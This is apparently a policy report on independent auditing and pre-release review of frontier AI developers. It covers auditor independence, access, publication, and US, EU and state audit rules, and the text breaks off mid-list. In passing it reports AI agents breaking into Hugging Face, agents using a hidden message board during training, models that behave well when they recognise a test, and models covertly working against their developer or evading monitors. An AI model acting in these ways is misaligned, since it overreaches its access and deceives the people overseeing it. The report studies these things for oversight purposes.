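The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. High-polluting plants had to submit an audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

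The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
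- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

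Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Repeat checks help less if auditors still compete for customers by being lenient, and random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

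### Choosing and paying in a field with few assessors

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but only a handful of organizations can assess a frontier developer, and they specialize. If only one of them is qualified to test for biological weapons risks, random selection will always pick it. A more practical rule would let an outside body choose the lead assessor, and the lead assessor would then hire specialists. The developer could object to a choice only by showing a specific conflict of interest.

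Repeat checks carry over better to AI assessment. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same saved version of the model. An assessor who reported five false results would then have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^5). This works for test results but not for an overall judgment of risk, which has no correct answer to compare it with.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a body to accredit and discipline auditors, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and some co-authors work for organizations that could expect to do the audits. A threat to disqualify bad auditors is also weaker when few others could replace them.

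There are three main ways to pay:

- The developer pays. Anthropic will pay Faculty, Accenture's AI business, for its assessment. This can bring in a large firm quickly, but Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore has more to lose than the assessment fee. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.
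- Donors pay. METR works this way, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. This removes the fee as a source of pressure, but not the dependence on developers for access. Donors can also lose interest.
- A central pool pays. Developers could contribute according to their size, with an outside body setting the fees and choosing who gets the work. This is closest to Gujarat, but someone would have to make every developer contribute.

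The Gujarat audits were priced below the cost of the work, which was an obvious warning sign. In AI, a similar sign would be a developer vetting individual members of the assessor's team. OpenAI can do this in many of its current arrangements, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Experts also move between assessors, governments and developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that three of its contributors have since changed jobs: one joined Anthropic, one joined OpenAI, and one joined a California state agency. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and companies have discussed a rule against working inside two developers at once. Both measures would protect independence but further shrink the supply of assessors.

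### How long an assessor serves

A visit of a few weeks may be enough to test one model, but not to learn whether a company follows its own procedures under pressure. Assessors who stay for years learn more, but may come to think of the staff as colleagues.

Rotating assessors, the usual remedy, does little if the next assessor also wants to be hired. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but the firms still falsified readings.

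Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend fixed, staggered terms for members of an oversight body, with removal only for cause. They sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. A long appointment that the developer can neither renew nor cut short would give an assessor the same protection.

The clearest warning sign would be a developer narrowing an assessor's access soon after a critical report. In one case so far, the opposite happened. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. That October, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But this was one company under heavy public scrutiny, and it could have chosen differently.

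### What an assessor can see

Access can range from a customer's view of a model to nearly everything its developer knows:

| Access | What it lets an assessor check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | Abilities that safeguards block; unreleased models |
| Versions without safeguards, with the chain of thought visible | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Abilities that need further training to bring out |
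| Model internals | Whether the model is hiding an ability or recognizes a test, as far as current methods can tell | Why the developer trained it that way |
| Training data, logs and computing records | Whether training rewarded bad behavior; whether the developer ran the tests it reported | Warnings that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews and internal messages | Whether people follow the written rules, and what worries them | Anything staff are afraid to say |
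| Models in internal use, with records of what they did | How the newest models behave in real work | Activity that the developer did not record |

An assessor can have one kind of access without the others. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees.

Interviews depend on staff feeling free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to speak. An agreement should therefore state what staff may tell an assessor and protect those who speak to one.

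Developers have good reasons to limit some access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Assessors can reduce the risk of theft by working in the developer's offices on its equipment. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests, or it could train its models for them.

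### What each assurance level allows an assessor to conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. They estimated the costs themselves, and the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
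| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All model internals, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
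| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

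The higher levels matter because an accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the company's risks. The developer may use a riskier version internally, or it may loosen a filter the day after the tests end. At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. At AAL-3, they keep monitoring for changes that would make their conclusions outdated.

An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public models would almost certainly have missed the message board that agents used during training in May. An AAL-2 audit might have found it through incident records or interviews, if the auditors had happened to ask the right team. An AAL-3 audit would have had a much better chance, because the auditors could have monitored training and read internal messages about safety as people wrote them.

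### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same, including giving evaluators employee-level access. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

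Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

The companies had announced these arrangements by December:

| Assessor | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
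| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Test models and whether they behave as intended | Early stage; paid by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI must pre-approve staff for substantive conversations |
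| METR | OpenAI | Look for harmful or unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyze model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

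METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. In AVERI's terms, this is probably AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3.

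But the team has only six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the projects are short and that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessors cannot read employees' Slack messages, though they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces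 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI announced its program only on November 16, so it is too early to judge the program by its results. Earlier work suggests that even short periods of inside access are useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

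### Models that recognize a test

Even an assessor with full access can reach the wrong conclusion if a model behaves well because it detects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behavior.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of an assessor's tests. If the model treated them like real work, the assessor could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar cases. But if it recognized 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 3%. Making the tests harder to recognize would help more than running more of the same kind.

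An assessor can also examine how models behave in real work instead of in tests. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models tried to undermine their controls during internal use, and whether monitors could see the reasoning behind such an attempt. This is a strong reason to give assessors access to internal records, which no outside test can replace.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a well-known case in which Anthropic's researchers set out to make models commit blackmail, a fact that much of the press coverage did not emphasize. Assessors should therefore report how many times they tried to produce a behavior and how the model acted in comparable situations without pressure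 toward that behavior.

### The standard an assessor applies

The easiest standard to apply is the developer's own safety framework, because the developer has already agreed to it. The assessor checks whether the developer did what it promised. But the developer could pass by promising less, as Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause shows. An outside standard prevents this, although experts still disagree about what many of the thresholds should be.

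Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and to choose their own measurements. Yoshino and Lemos would accept a company's own commitments as a standard if the company cannot change them whenever they become inconvenient.

An assessor can test a developer's argument before a settled standard exists, as METR did in May when it reviewed whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. METR found that one part of the evidence, a survey about how people used the model, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and loosely defined questions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

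A standard has probably failed if the developer changes it after seeing the results. An agreement can prevent this by specifying, before testing begins, which version applies.

### What an assessor may publish

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." But two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

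Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can publicly disagree with a cut without revealing the removed information. METR had already tried something similar in March, when it read an unredacted Anthropic risk report and assessed the company's decisions about what to withhold from the public (METR, 2026).

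Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars cutting a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

This rule guards against publishing office rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that outsiders are least able to get elsewhere. A neutral referee could decide disputed cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation when a developer and an auditor disagree about access, and they would have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason.

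Developers should still see a draft of the assessor's report so they can correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. A report that doesn't list what the assessor couldn't check deserves suspicion, because no assessor sees everything.

### Who must act on the findings

Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution presumably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected utilities at about a tenth of the plants at least once. It also reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which helps explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. An AI assessor with no regulator behind it has to rely on the developer's management or board, or on public pressure.

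A company can also bind itself to an outside body's decisions. Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on whether particular posts stay up, but the Board's wider policy recommendations are advisory. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. They want AI companies to create similar bodies that have irrevocable funding, control their own membership and publish reasons for their decisions.

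The 75% figure is the Board's own count and doesn't separate full adoption from partial. Critics also object that the Board's binding power covers individual posts but not the ranking systems that determine what billions of people see. A comparable AI body might have the power to overturn a decision about one user's account but not to stop a training run. Timing also matters more for AI, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed.

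Anthropic already has a body with more formal power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has appointed a majority of the company's directors. But Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override the trust in ways that outsiders do not understand well. They also cite another Board member, Suzanne Nossel, who complains that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behavior has no enforcement mechanism.

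A developer could give an outside body one narrow binding power, such as blocking a release until the developer has completed the tests it promised. That body should probably not be the assessor, because after approving a release the assessor would have a reason to play down problems that appeared later. The developer would have to reply publicly to other findings by a deadline. After each report, the assessor should return to check whether the developer made the changes it agreed to.

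## What audit rules require and who can stop a release

As of December 4, 2026, no American law in force required a frontier developer to have an outside audit. Illinois will require one from 2028. The White House Accord relies on promises, and the federal proposals are still bills or drafts. Of the rules compared here, only the European Union's already let regulators order a model off the market.

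| Rule | Who it covers | What gets checked | How often | Who approves the checker | What becomes public | What can follow a bad finding | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No outside audit; developers assess their own risks | No audit cycle | Nobody | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
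| California SB 813 | Outside assessors who want state recognition | The assessor's skills, methods and independence | The assessor reports yearly | A state agency | Criteria for recognition | The assessor can lose recognition | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling certain AI audits | The auditor's conduct and conflicts of interest | Yearly registration fee | The same agency registers auditors | A list of auditors | Removal from the list; referral to the attorney general | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
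| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside audit | No audit cycle | Nobody | Safety framework; transparency reports | State fines | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Yearly | The developer chooses, but the auditor must have proven competence | Safety framework; transparency reports | State enforcement | Signed; audits start in January 2028 |
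| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | The developer's own tests; the code usually adds outside evaluators | Before release, then regular updates | Nobody, but the EU can appoint experts for its own tests | Summaries, where needed | Orders to fix, restrict or recall the model; fines | Act in force; code voluntary |
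| White House Accord | Six companies | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Not set | Nobody named | Not set | A board committee hears about it | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; outside checks only for two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | Compliance with the developer's framework; for the largest, also whether safeguards are adequate | Yearly; for the largest, also at least every six months | Commerce Department, for the second check | A summary and a redacted report | A correction plan; an emergency halt if the risk is imminent | House bill, in committee |
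| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the developer's safety plan | Every six months | Federal licensing | Safety plan; risk results before each release | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models, above a revenue or research-spending threshold | The developer and its models | Regularly | Commerce registers evaluators | Safety plans; reports on new models | A judge can halt the model if the risk is severe and near | Private draft |

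### State laws

California's SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get some power to check. Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie team see this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and they want California to strengthen its supply of assessors. Developers currently have to describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any.

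Two laws signed on September 9, 2026 deal with the supply of auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations." These may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but not one that depends on the result. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer might still hire one because a court hearing a claim that AI caused harm can treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

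The second law regulates auditors' conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, which is much weaker because an auditor can still hope for an offer soon after the audit ends.

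Illinois is the first state to require developers to pay for an audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Each large developer must have a yearly audit of its compliance with the law and of its internal controls, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). A clean audit would not show that a model is safe, because the audit does not evaluate the model itself.

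New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and reports to the state, and it backs them with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Act differs from the state laws mainly in the government's powers, since Articles 92 and 93 let the European Commission run its own evaluation, demand fixes, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15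 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and find no one qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few assessors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

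### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems.
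2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

All four layers are within the company or its board. The board committee is the best protection against a rushed release, as long as its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

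CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and set dates. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

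This leaves six companies four weeks to hire auditors in a field that has very few. The first auditors will also be in place a month before the standards are due, so they may help write the standards they later apply.

The four layers and the December dates do not specify who approves an auditor, how long the auditor serves, what records it can see, how often it reports or what the public learns. No penalty applies for missing a date, and no outside body can order a fix. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time."

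The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law that required the companies to set standards together, or gave the job to a public body, would reduce the antitrust risk.

### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would give auditors full access to company records, staff and systems. The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

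In July, the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, so a developer could no longer pass simply by promising less in its framework.

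The bill counts safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This test is very loose, because a verifier who believed that a model would speed up medical research worldwide could use that benefit to excuse almost any risk.

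Developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The bill tries to counter this by revoking a verifier's license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. But verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

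The Foundation for American Innovation supports this design because it draws on specialists from industry and leaves Commerce to set the licensing criteria and step in only when a risk is imminent. But the duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client, so Commerce could keep the duty from ever starting by licensing nobody. Commerce could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

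Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require testing, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department.

### One bad finding under different rules

Suppose that in 2028 an outside assessor tests a model already on sale and finds that it can break into hospital networks without human help. The developer promised in its safety framework that a filter would stop 99% of requests for such attacks, but the filter stops only 80%.

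Under the Accord, the board committee learns of the finding because the auditor reports to it. Management or the board can order a better filter or withdraw the model. They have no deadline, and nobody outside the company has to be told.

In Illinois, a compliance audit should catch the broken promise. The state could then enforce the law against the developer, but that would probably take months. If the problem counted as a critical safety incident, the developer would have to tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A weak filter that nobody has yet exploited may not count. The main duties listed in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* don't include getting the state's permission to release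 a model. Audits are yearly, so a filter that got worse just after one audit might go unchecked for almost 12 months.

Under Anthropic's draft, the assessor would have to decide whether the finding was an "imminent enumerated risk" and, if so, tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the timing would depend on the court. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The judge could act only if the danger was foreseeable, near and as large as the catastrophes defined in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

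In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would include the outside evaluator's findings in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The Commission could order a better filter, or restrict or recall the model if necessary. It has no fixed deadline and may first hold talks with the developer. A recall would apply only to the EU market, so an American hospital would still be exposed to users outside the EU.

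The FRONTIER Act has the most precise timetable. For a very large developer:

| Time after the verifier's report | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Same day | Commerce and the developer both receive the report |
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the verifier what it will fix |
| Within 7 more days | The verifier gives an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate |
| Within 30 days | The developer sends Commerce its response and that opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

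Sending the report to Commerce and the developer at the same time is an improvement, because the developer can't suppress it. But the verifier can only recommend fixes, and the bill leaves Commerce to decide by regulation when they become mandatory.

If the verifier decided that the risk was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, sale or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order could last another 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

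An order would also bind a hosting provider that knew of the order and was working with the developer. It would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people unconnected to the developer had already downloaded.

Both American proposals set a high bar for a halt. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they caused far less than $1 billion in damage and injured no one. Commerce would have had to argue that much worse harm was near, using records that OpenAI had not yet assembled. These powers are better suited to a danger that an assessor has recognized than to one that nobody has noticed. A lower bar for short pauses, such as a week to complete a promised test, would be more useful in ordinary cases and would do developers less harm if the assessor was wrong.

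### Whether federal law should override state laws

The federal proposals would all override some state laws. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The act would not override general laws, rules for users or laws that protect children. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the subjects the FRONTIER Act covers.

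Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wants a single national framework to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that 50 different state laws would make America fall behind China.

State laws on frontier models differ less than this suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and in effect a national standard. A company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point. It would still have to report to several state offices, and a fourth state could pass an incompatible law.

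Opponents mainly argue that Congress might remove the state rules and then fail to update its own. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preventing states from acting "a generational mistake." Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, also opposed any override of state rules. Some Republicans in state government agree. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Texas state senator Angela Paxton said she wants a strong federal law but thinks states should keep their powers until one exists. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said his AI transparency bill never got a vote after the White House sent a short memo calling it "unfixable."

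The timing supports Paxton's position. If an override took effect as soon as the FRONTIER Act passed, state duties could disappear up to a year before the federal audits began. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state rules until the federal ones were working. It could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. Companies would still not have a single set of rules, but a weak federal law would do much less harm to safety.

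### Whether audits keep small firms out

An audit takes up engineers' time and can delay a product. It also has fixed costs that are harder for a small company to bear, so large developers may welcome a rule that hurts their smaller rivals. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. That support could come from concern about safety, commercial interest, or both.

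The proposed thresholds address much of this objection. A developer covered by the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A $1 million fee would be about 0.3% of that yearly spending. Even if staff time and delays made the true cost five times as high, it would be about 1.5%.

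The thresholds may exempt too many companies from audits. The FRONTIER Act requires the yearly audit only if a developer meets both the spending threshold and a revenue threshold of $50 million over the same three years. A research company that spent $3 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing would need no audit, even though the model might be as dangerous as any on the market. It would still have to publish a report on any model it released and tell Commerce about serious incidents, and Commerce could order an emergency halt. The framework behind Anthropic's draft avoids this gap because it covers a company that trains very large models if the company has either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

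For a smaller company, a shortage of auditors could be a bigger barrier than the fee. If the largest developers book all the qualified teams, the company might have to delay a release until one is free. The rules can also favor established audit firms over new ones. California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence requirements, but a new nonprofit that specializes in AI safety would have to meet all of them.

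### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

The elections have already affected the override dispute. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

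The new majorities take their seats in January, when bills that have not passed will lapse. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees in July, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats will control those committees but will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted. A federal audit law therefore still needs Republican support or the president's consent.

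States face fewer obstacles than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Several of these states could copy the Illinois audit rule before Congress agrees on one. Companies would then have more reason to accept a federal law, and states would have more to lose if it overrode theirs.

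## How governments test models before release

In a pre-release review, a government examines a model before the public can use it. The review tests the model itself while the developer can still fix or withhold it, whereas the yearly audit that Illinois will require checks whether a developer followed its procedures. In June 2026, the US government forced one frontier model offline and delayed another before it had settled how such reviews should work.

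### The steps of a review

Suppose the developer of the model that finds flaws in hospital software wants to release it. A complete review would have eight steps.

1. Trigger. The developer finds out whether its model needs a review. The trigger could be an amount of training compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.
2. Secure access. Government testers get to use the model with and without its safeguards. The two sides agree on who may use it and how to protect the weights and the test results.
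3. Tests. The testers measure what the model can do without safeguards, for instance by having it attack a copy of a hospital's network. They then try to get past the safeguards.
4. Deadline. The clock starts when the testers have working access and runs out on a fixed date. Any extension needs a stated reason.
5. Finding. The testers report what the model adds to what attackers can already do with other models, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass.
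6. Negotiation over safeguards. The developer proposes a fix, such as a stricter filter, and the testers attack the fixed version.
7. Decision. An official allows the release, attaches conditions, limits the first users or orders a delay, and gives written reasons.
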